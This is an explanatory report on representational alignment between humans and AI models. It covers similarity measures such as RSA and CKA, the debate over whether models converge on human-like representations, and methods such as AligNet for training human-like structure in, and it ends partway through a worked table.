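# Representational alignment: whether AI systems that represent the world as people do would reason, decide and behave in human-compatible ways

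## What it means for a person and a machine to share a representation

Representational alignment is the degree to which two information-processing systems internally organise the same things in the same way. The systems may be two people, a person and a monkey, or a person and an artificial neural network, which is a program made of many simple connected units whose connection strengths come from training on data. Cognitive scientists and neuroscientists have compared such systems for decades. AI researchers have since taken up the subject, partly because they hope that a machine that represents the world as people do would also reason, decide and behave in ways people can anticipate, understand and accept.

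People group lizards with other animals. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) reports that a widely used type of image classifier represents lizards as close to some plants and fruits, which share their colour, texture or background. Such a classifier can still label photographs of lizards correctly, but problems arise when a task depends on what a lizard resembles. If someone shows it one lizard as an example of an animal and asks for more animals, its representations favour some plants over a dog.

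### What a representation is, and how researchers get at one

In this literature, a representation is the pattern of internal activity that encodes an input in a brain or network and is used in later processing. In a network, the pattern is a list of numbers. When the network processes a photograph, each unit in a given layer (one stage of the processing) takes a value, and together these values specify a point in a space with one dimension per unit. Lampinen and Greff (2025), in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, describe this space as a map on which two sheep lie close together and a sheep and a cake lie far apart. Measuring a brain gives a similar list, with one number for each recorded cell or each small block of tissue in a scan.

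Researchers with access to a network can read every value in it, but they have to choose a layer, and the same network can look more or less human depending on that choice. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* compared networks with human behaviour layer by layer. In convolutional networks, an older design that passes small filters over an image, the match always peaked in the final layer. In vision transformers (a newer design) trained on pictures with captions, it peaked in the middle layers.

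With people, researchers have to infer the representation. The direct way is to ask people to rate how similar two things are. Researchers can also count how often people confuse two things, or time how long people take to tell them apart. A popular alternative is the odd-one-out task, in which a person sees three pictures and picks the one least like the other two. Lampinen and Greff report that people and vision models both pick the cake when shown a tapir, a sheep and a birthday cake. When shown a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people pick the starfish, but most vision models pick the cat because they rely on background colour and texture.

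*Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) shows how to turn such choices into a representation. It defines the similarity of two objects as the probability that people leave the two together, across many different third objects. The paper uses 4.7 million human choices over 1,854 objects. These cover less than half a percent of the roughly one billion possible triplets, so a statistical model has to estimate the rest. The model gives each object scores on a small set of shared dimensions, such as how food-related or how round it is, and adjusts the scores until they predict the choices.

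They then gave the same task to a network, the image classifier VGG-16. For each triplet they took the activations in the second-to-last layer and computed the dot product of each pair (the sum of the two lists multiplied unit by unit). The picture outside the pair with the highest dot product was the odd one out. The human choices yielded 68 dimensions and the network's 70, but the dimensions differed in kind, which a single similarity score would not have revealed. Two expert raters judged most of the human dimensions to be about meaning, while more of the network's were about appearance or mixed the two. Four other networks showed the same tendency.

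Similarity judgements are behaviour, so they might reflect how people answer questions more than how they encode objects. Brain recordings can help address this concern. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* compares human similarity judgements with functional MRI, which locates activity through changes in blood flow, and magnetoencephalography, which tracks the brain's magnetic fields millisecond by millisecond. Objects that people judged similar also tended to produce similar activity in large parts of the visual cortex, and the correspondence appeared as early as 80 to 100 milliseconds after the picture did. This early timing suggests that the judgements draw on something in perception, though a correlation can't show that people use that activity when they answer.

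### Representation, behaviour and values

Three senses of "alignment" are easy to run together.

- Representational alignment is about internal structure. A person and a network have it, for these items, if both encode a lizard as closer to a dog than to a leaf.
- Behavioural alignment is the degree to which two systems give the same outputs, including the same mistakes. A person and a network have it if both mistake the same well-camouflaged lizard for a leaf.
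- Value alignment is the degree to which a system acts on what people want or judge acceptable. A household robot has it, on one occasion at least, if it finds a lizard in the kitchen and carries it outside alive because the family wants it unharmed.

Identical behaviour doesn't establish that two systems share the same representations. In *Getting aligned on representational alignment*, a review covering cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning, Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) give the example of quicksort and bubblesort, two sorting programs that return the same sorted list by different steps. If two systems behave differently, they must differ in their representations, in how they turn representations into outputs, or in both. Systems with identical representations would behave identically if they also turned those representations into outputs in exactly the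 same way. A person and a network don't meet that condition, and their representations match only in part, so experiments are needed to find out how much of their behaviour matches as a result.

Sharing a representation does not guarantee sharing values. The robot could represent lizards exactly as the family does and still step on this one. Sucholutsky and colleagues note that value alignment is hard to define and measure, and that researchers usually fall back on checking a model's outputs. In their view, this approach is weak because a model may look aligned in a constrained test without remaining so afterwards. This is one reason researchers are interested in what happens inside the model.

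### A comparison worked by hand

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) lets researchers compare a brain with a network, even though no part of one corresponds to any particular part of the other, by comparing distances between items. The researcher shows both systems the same items and records how differently each system treats each pair. This gives a table for each system, called a dissimilarity matrix, and the researcher then correlates the two matrices.

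Three items are enough to show the procedure. The dissimilarities below are invented, with 0 for "identical" and larger numbers for "more different".

| Pair | Human | Human rank | Model | Model rank | Rank difference | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lizard–dog | 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| dog–leaf | 0.8 | 2 | 0.9 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| lizard–leaf | 0.9 | 3 | 0.2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Written out in full, each matrix would have three rows and three columns, with zeros down the diagonal and every pair appearing twice, so these three numbers hold everything in it. The squared rank differences add up to 6. With $m = 3$ pairs, the Spearman rank correlation is

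$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{m(m^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 6}{3 \times 8} = -0.5$$

A value of 1 would mean that both systems rank the pairs in the same order, and −1 that they rank them in opposite orders. Most of the disagreement comes from lizard and leaf, which are the most different pair for the human and the most alike for the model. In an odd-one-out task, the same numbers predict that the human would pick the leaf, because the human's closest pair is lizard and dog, and that the model would pick the dog, because its closest pair is lizard and leaf.

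Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, argue that because a brain scan may distort distances in ways nobody has modelled, it is safer to expect a model to predict only the order of the distances, not their sizes. When some candidate models predict ties (for instance, a model on which all animals are equally alike), they prefer Kendall's $\tau_A$ to Spearman's rank correlation, because Spearman's can favour such a crude model over the true one. Kendall's $\tau_A$ is calculated by taking the pairs two at a time and checking whether both systems order them the same way. Here the systems agree once and disagree twice, which gives −1/3.

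Real studies need far more than three items. Three items give only three pairs, which can be ordered in six ways, and three of those orders have a Spearman correlation of −0.5 or lower with the human order, so this result could easily be luck. Nili and colleagues' software requires at least 20 items for its shuffling test, which compares a correlation with those from randomly relabelled items. Adding items helps because the number of pairs grows quickly. The 92 images in one well-known data set give 4,186 pairs.

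### Centred kernel alignment

Researchers who compare two networks often use another measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Simon Kornblith and colleagues introduced in 2019. It starts from the activations themselves. Let $X$ be a table with one row per item and one column per unit of the first system, and $Y$ the same for the second system, with the items in the same order. Subtract from each column its own average. In its simplest, linear form,

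$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^{\top}Y \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ means: square every entry of the table, add them up and take the square root. The top line looks opaque but has a simple reading. For every pairing of items (each item with itself included), take their dot product in the first system, multiply it by their dot product in the second, and add up the results. The total is large when items that lie in the same direction from the average in one system also do so in the other. The bottom line rescales the total so that the score runs from 0 to 1.

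CKA ignores several things on purpose:

- the order of the units, and more generally any rotation of the whole space;
- overall scale, so doubling every activation changes nothing;
- a constant added to any unit, which the subtraction of averages removes;
- the number of units, which need not be the same in the two systems.

It is, however, sensitive to uneven stretching. If a network exaggerated the direction that separates animals from plants and left the others alone, the similarity score between the original and altered networks would usually drop. Neither CKA nor RSA measures how the rest of the system uses the activity, so both would still count a distinction that is large in a layer but plays no part in any later decision.

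The two measures can also give very different impressions of the same data. If the invented dissimilarities above are straight-line distances between activation patterns, linear CKA is about 0.39, while the rank correlation was −0.5. These results are consistent because CKA can't go below zero and uses the sizes of the distances, while Spearman's measure uses only their order. A claim that a model is "40 percent aligned" with people therefore means little unless the reader knows the measure, the layer and the items.

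### How high a score could go

People disagree with one another, so no model can agree with all of them. The noise ceiling is the best score a model can be expected to reach, estimated from how much people agree. For RSA, Nili and colleagues place it between an upper and a lower bound. For the upper bound, the researcher averages everybody's dissimilarity matrices (after converting them to ranks, if the comparison uses ranks) and correlates each person's matrix with that average. This overestimates the ceiling because the average includes each person's own noise. For the lower bound, the researcher correlates each person's matrix with the average of everyone else's, which slightly underestimates the ceiling because that average is based on less data.

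Researchers can use the ceiling to decide whether to improve the model or the data. If the best model falls short of the ceiling, a better model is possible. If the best model reaches a low ceiling, the data are too noisy to show what the model still gets wrong.

The odd-one-out task also has a floor, since random guesses match a human choice one time in three, or 33.3 percent. Muttenthaler and colleagues put the ceiling at 66.67 percent for human choices on the THINGS object images, the same 1,854 objects that Mahner and colleagues used. A model that scored 50 percent would be halfway from guessing to the ceiling. A ceiling of this kind is not a hard limit. On triplets from broadly different categories, individual people agreed with one another 61.92 percent of the time, but the study scored models against the majority answer, so a model that tracks the majority well can beat that figure.

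### Where the idea came from

The idea of comparing relations rather than things goes back to the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman. In 1970 they proposed looking for a match between the relations among things and the relations among their representations, which they called a second-order isomorphism. If a leaf is more like a blade of grass than like a dog, then the representation of the leaf should be closer to that of the grass than to that of the dog. There is little point in looking for a resemblance between the leaf and its representation, because nothing in a person's head turns green and flat when they think of a leaf.

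Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, gave neuroscientists a working method based on this principle. To test a computer model against brain recordings, researchers first had to decide which unit of the model went with which recorded cell or block of tissue. Comparing dissimilarity matrices removes that step. In a companion study from the same year, Kriegeskorte and other colleagues compared the inferior temporal cortex, a region that helps to recognise objects, in monkeys and people. The monkey data came from electrode recordings of 674 single cells and the human data from scans of 316 blocks of tissue, so the cells and blocks could not be paired up. The two dissimilarity matrices nonetheless had much the same structure.

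Machine-learning researchers took up similar comparisons, often under other names ("latent space alignment", "concept alignment", "model alignment"), and the three fields kept reinventing one another's methods. The review by Sucholutsky and colleagues, which appeared in October 2025 after a first version in 2023, tries to give them a common language. It defines representational alignment as the extent to which the internal representations of two or more systems agree, and breaks a typical study into five parts that the researcher controls. In the monkey study these are:

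- the data, a set of images;
- the two systems, monkey and human;
- the measurements, from electrodes in one case and a scanner in the other;
- the embeddings, meaning the form in which the researcher compares the measurements, here dissimilarity matrices;
- the alignment function, which turns the two embeddings into one score, here a correlation.

Two studies of the same network can disagree because they differ in any one of these.

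The review also sorts the research by aim. Measuring alignment means scoring two systems as they stand, as in the monkey study. Bridging means finding a shared space that fits both sets of representations, so that, for example, neuroscientists can pool scans from people whose brains differ in shape, or one program can work with both pictures and captions. Increasing alignment means changing at least one of the systems, for example by training a vision model until its odd-one-out choices look more like people's. The aim affects the choice of measure. Training works by small adjustments, each of which has to improve the score slightly. A rank correlation can't guide these adjustments because it stays the same until two pairs swap places. An ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the matrices changes smoothly, so researchers can train on it.

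### What the disagreement is about

Researchers can agree on all of these measures and still disagree about what a high score would be worth. This report takes up five positions:

- Capable systems will come to share human representations unaided, because they learn from the same world as people do.
- Developers should train human-like representations in, because ordinary training leaves gaps such as the misplaced lizard.
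- A machine needs to share people's concepts before it can learn their values.
- Developers should copy human decisions directly, whatever the representations behind them look like.
- Human likeness is the wrong goal, since people make mistakes and a machine that errs differently may be more useful to them.

Researchers disagree about whether similar representations mean similar reasoning and decisions, whether people can better predict and understand a system that represents the world as they do, and whether a system that represents human values acts on them.

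## The view that capable systems come to share human representations unaided

On this view, a system that learns enough about the world will group lizards with dogs rather than leaves without being taught to, because that grouping helps with many tasks. Grouping a lizard with leaves is then a sign of a weak model, and developers who want human-like representations mostly need to wait for better models. The two main statements of this view are the Platonic Representation Hypothesis from machine learning and the natural abstraction hypothesis from AI alignment research.

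### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that neural networks are converging on one shared statistical model of reality, even when they differ in design, in training objective and in whether they learn from pictures or text. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects on a wall. In the analogy, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and the networks learn something about the reality behind them. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), the paper grew out of meetings that began in early 2023, when researchers could see that scaling up models worked but not why.

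Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence.

- **More tasks.** A network that only has to tell lizards from birthday cakes can get by on colour. If it also has to predict what moves and what eats what, colour is no longer enough. Each extra task rules out some representations, so general systems have fewer to choose from.
- **More capacity.** If there is a best representation for the usual training objectives, a larger network is more likely to be able to express it. Two small networks may settle on different compromises where two large ones would both find the optimum.
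- **A bias to simplicity.** A large network could also fit its data in some needlessly complicated way of its own. Deep networks tend to find simple fits, and the paper argues that this tendency grows with size.

The paper also offers a mathematical candidate for the shared representation. Suppose a network learns by looking at pairs of observations and guessing whether they occurred close together in time or were drawn at random. Under some conditions, the best such network gives each observation a list of numbers such that, up to a constant, the dot product of two lists equals

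$$K_{\mathrm{PMI}}(a,b) = \log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that $a$ and $b$ occur close together. This quantity, called pointwise mutual information, compares how often two things turn up together with how often they would by chance. If lizards and rocks appear together four times as often as chance predicts, its value is log 4, or about 1.39.

Suppose every event in the world produces exactly one picture and one caption, and no two events share either. Pictures then occur together exactly as often as the events behind them, and so do captions. A network trained on pictures and a network trained on captions would therefore learn the same dot products, even though neither was trained on the other's data. The argument depends heavily on that one-to-one assumption, and real captions don't satisfy it, since a caption like "A lizard on a rock" fits thousands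 of photographs.

Huh and colleagues measured convergence in real networks with a mutual nearest-neighbour score. They took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures that a vision model places closest to it, and the ten other captions that a language model places closest to its caption. The score is the share of the ten pictures whose captions are among the ten captions, averaged over all the pictures. Better language models matched vision models more closely, and the language models that matched best also did better on tests of common sense and arithmetic. Among 78 vision models, those that could do more visual tasks had more similar representations.

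The highest score between a vision model and a language model was only 0.16 out of a possible 1, meaning that on average fewer than two of the ten neighbours coincided. Chance would give about 0.01, so the agreement is real, but the paper leaves open whether the remaining 0.84 is noise or a major difference that still needs explaining.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" also describes likely limits on convergence. When two kinds of data hold different information, models trained on them can agree only on what the data share. For example, words can't fully convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and no picture can convey "I believe in the freedom of speech." Models built for one narrow task may not converge either. Some of the convergence may also have a sociological explanation. AI researchers often try to imitate human reasoning, so their systems might become human-like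 even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

### Natural abstractions, and where people come in

The natural abstraction hypothesis starts from the physical world rather than from neural networks. Wentworth (2021), in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, suggests that some physical subsystems affect distant things in ways that a short summary can capture. For nearly every purpose, a person across the room from a lizard needs to know only its size, its location and the direction it is running in, not the position of every molecule in it. Wentworth claims that such summaries are the objects and categories people recognise, and that a wide range of learning systems will find roughly the same ones.

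The two ideas are close enough that Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, lists the Platonic paper among the outputs of the natural-abstractions programme. But they differ in what they claim about people. Wentworth's hypothesis is about human concepts, and would fail if machines agreed with one another on concepts that people don't have. The Platonic hypothesis is about neural networks. Huh and colleagues cite brains as supporting evidence because brains and networks face the same problem of extracting structure from images, text and sound. *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, a 2025 review, infers that if scale and competence push models toward an ideal representation that brains also have, larger and more competent models should match brain activity better. The review treats this as a prediction to check, and for vision the record is poor.

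Wentworth's version matters to alignment researchers because it counts the things people care about among the natural concepts, so an engineer could hope to find those concepts in a trained system and use them to direct it. A comment, apparently by Wentworth, under the essay *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* limits the claim. It gives a probability of about 70 percent, later at least 85, that the inputs to human values are natural abstractions, but describes it as more uncertain whether the values themselves are. For example, a lizard might be a natural concept even if "we should carry it outside" is not.

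Another objection is that natural abstractions may not be unique. A reader commenting on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* separates the claim that natural abstractions are useful from the claim that there is only one set of them. Alignment becomes much easier only if the second claim is true, since a machine could otherwise settle on a different set that served it equally well. The reader cites competing schools in science as evidence that several sets can coexist.

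### Human-like structure that nobody trained in

Colour is a simple example of AI systems coming to match people without being designed to. Language models trained only on text place colour words at distances that resemble the distances people perceive between the colours. Huh and colleagues reproduced this finding, then built a second colour map from how often colours occur near one another in photographs. The text and photograph maps were roughly the same, and both resembled a standard map of human colour perception.

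Changde Du and colleagues, in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2025), gave the odd-one-out task to language models, including some that also accept images. None had been trained on human similarity judgements. The researchers collected 4.7 million choices over the 1,854 everyday objects in THINGS and extracted 66 dimensions that people could interpret. The objects clustered by meaning much as they do for humans, and the representations also matched activity patterns in brain regions that respond to bodies, places and faces.

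Language models and brains also seem to process speech in a similar order. In *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain corresponds to layered hierarchy of large language models* (2025), Ariel Goldstein and colleagues recorded from electrodes in people listening to a podcast. They used the activity in each layer of a language model to predict the brain's response at different times around each word. Deeper layers best predicted later responses, especially in language areas such as Broca's area. This match in order is more specific than a single overall score because it connects stages of processing in the two systems. It doesn't show that the brain does the same computations, since a model fitted to predict one system from another can succeed for several reasons.

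Language models are also not entirely unaided, because they learn from text that people wrote using human concepts. A model that groups lizards with dogs may simply have picked up the grouping from human descriptions. These findings therefore support the claim that human-like structure can arise without training on human judgements, but they are much weaker evidence that any capable learner would develop it, whatever its data. Vision models that learn from unlabelled photographs are a better test of that stronger claim, although people chose and framed the photographs.

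### How much of the agreement is chance

It helps to know how far machines agree with one another before comparing them with people. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that common similarity scores can rise with network size even when the networks have nothing in common.

One cause is width, the number of units in a layer. With many units and few test items, two unrelated sets of activations will share some pattern by chance, and CKA counts this as similarity. Gröger and colleagues show that this chance similarity grows with the ratio of units to items. The other cause is depth. Researchers seldom know which layers to compare, so they try every pair and report the best score. Two networks with 10 layers each give 100 pairs that could match by chance, and two with 40 layers each give 1,600. Larger models are usually both wider and deeper,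 so both effects tend to raise their scores.

Gröger and colleagues remove these effects with a procedure they call null calibration. For a picture model and a language model, it works as follows.

1. Compute the similarity score for every pair of layers and keep the highest.
2. Shuffle the captions, so that each picture is paired with a random caption. Use the same shuffle in every layer.
3. Compute all the layer scores again and keep the highest. Whatever similarity remains is accidental.
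4. Repeat the shuffling many times. With 200 shuffles there are now 201 scores, including the real one.
5. Sort the scores and take the one 95 percent of the way up, here the 191st, as the threshold $\tau$.
6. Rescale the real score $s$, whose maximum is 1, so that anything at or below the threshold becomes 0 and perfect similarity stays at 1:

$$s_{\mathrm{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\, 0\right)$$

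In an invented example, a pair of small models scores 0.30 with a threshold of 0.10, and a pair of large models scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.36. Larger models seem to agree much more by raw score, but this trend disappears after calibration, when both pairs score about 0.22.

Gröger and colleagues applied the procedure to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same 1,024 pictures and captions as Huh and colleagues. Before calibration, CKA, which compares the whole layout of the items, had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's capability. After calibration the correlation was 0.45, and they found no systematic rise with model size. The nearest-neighbour score hardly changed, and its correlation stayed near 0.85. This makes sense because the accidental part of a nearest-neighbour score depends on the number of neighbours and items, which the researcher fixes, not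 on the width of the network.

The paper concludes that models converge on which items are near each other, but that the evidence for a shared overall layout largely disappears. It also reports no agreement on the actual distances between neighbours. It proposes a narrower form of the Platonic hypothesis, called the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis after Plato's student. This form is narrower because a shared full layout guarantees shared neighbours, but not the reverse.

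### Near neighbours, distances and the argument over scale

Shared neighbourhoods may be a rather coarse kind of agreement. With only 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbours of a car might just be the other vehicles. When Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million in *Back into Plato's Cave*, the score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a larger collection, the vision model can find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car, so their choices don't match even though both are reasonable.

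The score doesn't have to collapse like this. Pairs of vision models, and pairs of language models, kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections. Agreement between vision and language models also stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues set the neighbourhood to 1 percent of the collection. So the two kinds of model share broad categories, but much of the finer arrangement is specific to images or to text.

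Longer captions only partly close the gap between vision and language models. On a standard set of labelled photographs, agreement improved as captions grew to between 100 and 250 words, then levelled off. Using RSA, vision and language models reached 51 to 58 percent of the agreement that vision models had with each other over the whole set, and 77 to 85 percent within single categories. This does not quite fit the paper's summary that the gap is largest for the finest structure. The distinction between coarse and fine structure clearly matters, but it may not explain all of the disagreement.

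Koepke and colleagues also checked whether newer language models continued the upward trend from 2024. As these models improved on tests of reasoning and general knowledge, their match with vision models levelled off. The trend partly continued on tests closer to predicting the next word. The paper kept the vision models fixed, so better ones might allow more agreement, although the levelling off appeared with all four sizes of vision model it tried.

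In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (September 2026), You, Jang and colleagues argued that Gröger and colleagues had compared measures that differ in two ways. The nearest-neighbour score is local and depends only on which items are related, while CKA is global and also depends on numerical similarities. To separate these differences, You and colleagues built a global measure that does not compare distances. They connected all the items in each model into a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that joins every item, and counted the links that two trees share.

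All 204 vision–language pairs shared more links than chance would predict, even after calibration, and larger models generally shared more. You and colleagues then gave a shared link less weight the more the two models disagreed about its length. At a middle setting, a 10 percent mismatch cuts a link's weight to about 0.39. Overall scores at this setting fell to 39 percent of their original values for neighbours and 35 percent for trees. Stricter agreement on distance also weakened the rise with model size for both neighbours and trees, which is more telling because the method guarantees some fall in scores. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on which things are related, locally and globally, and much less on how far apart those things are.

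*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, October 2026) disputes parts of all these readings. Shi and colleagues point out that a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. On the pairs they studied, such links made up about 88 percent of the links that two trees shared, so the tree score mostly repeats the nearest-neighbour score. The remaining links matched more often than chance, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this improved with model size. The case for global convergence in You and colleagues' paper is therefore considerably weaker than it first looked.

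The same paper also reopens the question of global layout. For CKA, the accidental score is highest in layers whose activity spreads over many directions. Gröger and colleagues base their threshold on the highest accidental score among all the layer pairs, which may come from a different pair than the best real match. If this threshold rises faster than the real score as models grow, calibration can erase or reverse a trend. Shi and colleagues measured the trend as the rank correlation between a language model's size and its best CKA score with a vision model, averaged over the vision models.

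| Language-model family | Trend before calibration | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they compared layers chosen in advance, the calibrated trend kept its direction in all four families. This is a serious objection to treating the vanished CKA trend as evidence against global convergence, but it isn't strong evidence for it. The OpenLLaMA and LLaMA-1 families contained only three sizes each, too few for a convincing trend. In one family, rescaling the activations differently also changed a CKA trend from 0.70 to −1.00, and had much the same effect on the nearest-neighbour score. Shi and colleagues say that global convergence remains an open question, which seems right.

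They also explain at least part of the collapse that Koepke and colleagues saw. Ten neighbours among 15 million items cover a much smaller region than ten among 1,024, so the test has become finer, and a lower score need not mean that the models share less than before. Koepke and colleagues largely accept that description but dispute whether agreement on the coarse test counts as convergence on one representation. The finer test is hard to dismiss for anyone hoping that a machine will find human concepts unaided, because people care about many distinctions within categories such as "animal" and "vehicle".

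Recent work has also looked for convergence in how representations affect a model's output. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) takes, for each word, the direction of internal activity that most increases a model's tendency to produce it. Across vision and language models, these sets of directions mostly match after one set is rotated. When the researchers rotated a word's direction from a text-only model and added it to one region of an image inside a vision–language model, the second model reported a different object there. This is evidence of a causal effect, not just a correlation. However, both models had learned from text, so they were not fully independent, and the experiment involved no people.

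### Convergence on people

Networks could agree with one another completely and still disagree with people. For example, two image classifiers might both represent a lizard as similar to a leaf, while people see the two as very different. Agreement among models supports the claim that they come to share human representations only if whatever makes the models converge also leads human minds to the same representations, and this needs its own evidence.

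Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues, in *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2023), compared many vision models with three sets of human judgements of object similarity. A model's training data and objective affected how well it matched those judgements much more than its size and design, which had essentially no effect. Models trained on larger and more varied data did better than models trained on the usual set of labelled photographs, which fits part of the Platonic argument. But the paper concludes that scaling alone is unlikely to produce human-like concepts. The models represented food and animals well, but not royal or sports-related objects. This may be because photographs show what a crown looks like but leave out most of what makes it royal.

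Mahner and colleagues' finding that image networks rely more on appearance than people do supports the same conclusion. Language models learn about meaning from text, but their concepts also differ from people's. Chen Shani and colleagues' *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) compared these concepts with classic psychological data on how people categorise things. The models formed broad categories that matched human ones, but they were worse at finer distinctions within a category, such as how typical a member is. People judge a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin, for instance, and this affects how they use the word. Shani and colleagues suggest that the models compress information more aggressively than people do, while human concepts keep detail that is useful in context.

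Brain recordings are the hardest test of this view so far. If systems move toward a representation that brains share as they become more capable, better vision models should predict brain responses better. Mineault (2026) argues in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* that they no longer do. Networks account for only about half of the variation in the responses of nerve cells in the inferior temporal cortex, the object-recognition region, and according to Mineault, such scores have stayed at a similar level for ten years while the models have improved enormously at visual tasks. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) found that once a vision model labels more than about 70 percent of test images correctly, further gains in accuracy go with a worse match to these cells.

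The results for human behaviour are less consistent. Linsley and colleagues found that more accurate models also matched human judgements less well. Gokce and Schrimpf, also in 2025, found that behavioural alignment kept improving with more training data while the match with brain activity levelled off. Muttenthaler and colleagues had found that model size had hardly any effect. These studies varied different things and used different human data, so they don't directly contradict one another. None of them shows representations and behaviour steadily becoming more human-like together, which would have to happen for simply waiting to work.

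Mineault still regards convergence as the default, and thinks this makes the divergences worth studying, since they may reveal what is peculiar to brains. One divergence is that networks appear to have dimensions that brain activity can't predict. In contrast, Chen and Bonner found in 2025 that brains and networks share a small number of universal dimensions, which also recur across networks of different designs. Mineault thinks both can be true. The shared dimensions account for a large part of the variation, so measures that give more weight to large differences show good agreement, but each network can also have many smaller dimensions of its own that these measures barely detect. Every system could then represent a lizard as similar to other animals, while a decision could still depend on one of the small dimensions that people don't have.

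## The view that human-like representations should be trained in

Supporters of this view want developers to train models on data about how people judge similarity, to fill the gaps that ordinary training leaves. Their main reason is that people learn quickly. Someone who has seen one lizard can usually recognise another, even if it is a different colour and on a different rock, while vision models often fail when pictures differ from those they were trained on. If human concepts are part of what makes people good at this, a model that organises things the same way should also learn from fewer examples.

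Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, imagine a 16th-century alchemist meeting a 21st-century chemist. Both know the same materials well, but the alchemist would learn little from watching the chemist's experiments because he sorts materials in a way that doesn't fit how they behave. He lacks the right inductive bias, the prior assumptions that determine what a learner concludes from a few examples. The analogy supports human-like representations only where those representations are accurate, and they name protein folding as a field that needs other biases. They make a separate claim that shared representations are a precursor to expressing common values.

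### The gap, and early attempts to close it

According to Muttenthaler and colleagues, vision models represent close relations, such as those between dog breeds, fairly well. They do much worse on broad relations, such as that between a dog and a fish, which are both animals but look very different. Human representations depend heavily on broad features like whether a thing is alive.

More of the usual training may not help. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025) tested vision transformers against human ratings of distorted pictures. Larger models, longer training and stronger random alteration of the training pictures usually improve classification, but each made the models match people less closely. These ratings concern low-level appearance, so the result only parallels the problem of missing broad categories.

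*Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025) summarises several remedies that researchers had already tried. The neural harmonizer (2022) trained networks to classify pictures using the same parts of each picture that people use. DreamSim (2023) trained finished vision models further on human similarity judgements. gLocal (2023) left the network unchanged and applied a linear map to its representations. Simple maps had made models more human-like but worse at other tasks. gLocal avoided this by fitting the broad layout of the representations to human judgements while keeping each item's near neighbours in place.

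### How AligNet works

AligNet, which Muttenthaler and colleagues published in *Nature* in November 2025, extends this approach to whole networks. The human choices in THINGS cover only one photograph of each object, which is too little data for this, so AligNet fits one network to these choices and then uses that network to imitate human answers about far more pictures.

1. **Fit a teacher.** The teacher is SigLIP-So400m, a vision model trained on pictures with captions. The researchers keep it fixed and learn an affine map, $x' = Wx + b$, which can stretch, rotate and shift the space of its representations. They adjust $W$ and $b$ until the dot products between mapped representations predict people's odd-one-out choices.
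2. **Include human uncertainty.** A recorded choice names one picture even when people would have been split. A separate statistical model estimates the probability of each answer, and the map learns to match these probabilities, called soft labels.
3. **Protect the teacher's fine structure.** During the fitting, a penalty grows as $W$ departs from a map that merely rescales everything. This helps near neighbours stay near.
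4. **Cluster a larger collection.** The teacher represents 1.28 million photographs from ImageNet, a standard labelled collection, and an algorithm sorts them into clusters by similarity.
5. **Make synthetic triplets.** The researchers draw two pictures from one cluster and a third from another, and the teacher supplies a probability for each answer. They made 10 million triplets this way and found that more brought no further benefit.
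6. **Train the students.** They fine-tune other vision models until their probabilities match the teacher's. A second penalty grows with the squared distance between a student's new and old weights, so that it keeps most of what it already knew.

The probabilities come from a function called the softmax. If $S_{ij}$ is the dot product of pictures $i$ and $j$, the probability that these two are the closest pair, leaving $k$ as the odd one out, is

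$$q(\{i,j\}) = \frac{e^{S_{ij}/\tau}}{e^{S_{ij}/\tau} + e^{S_{ik}/\tau} + e^{S_{jk}/\tau}}$$

A higher temperature $\tau$ makes the three probabilities more equal, so the answer is less decisive. AligNet sets $\tau$ to 1 for the teacher and 100 for the students. The similarities in this example are invented.

| Closest pair | Odd one out | Teacher similarity | Teacher probability | Student similarity | Student probability |
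|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lizard–dog | leaf | 2.0 | 0.74 | 100 | 0.23 |
| lizard–leaf | dog | 0.5 | 0.16 | 200 | 0.63 |
| dog–leaf | lizard | 0.0 | 0.10 | 50 | 0.14 |

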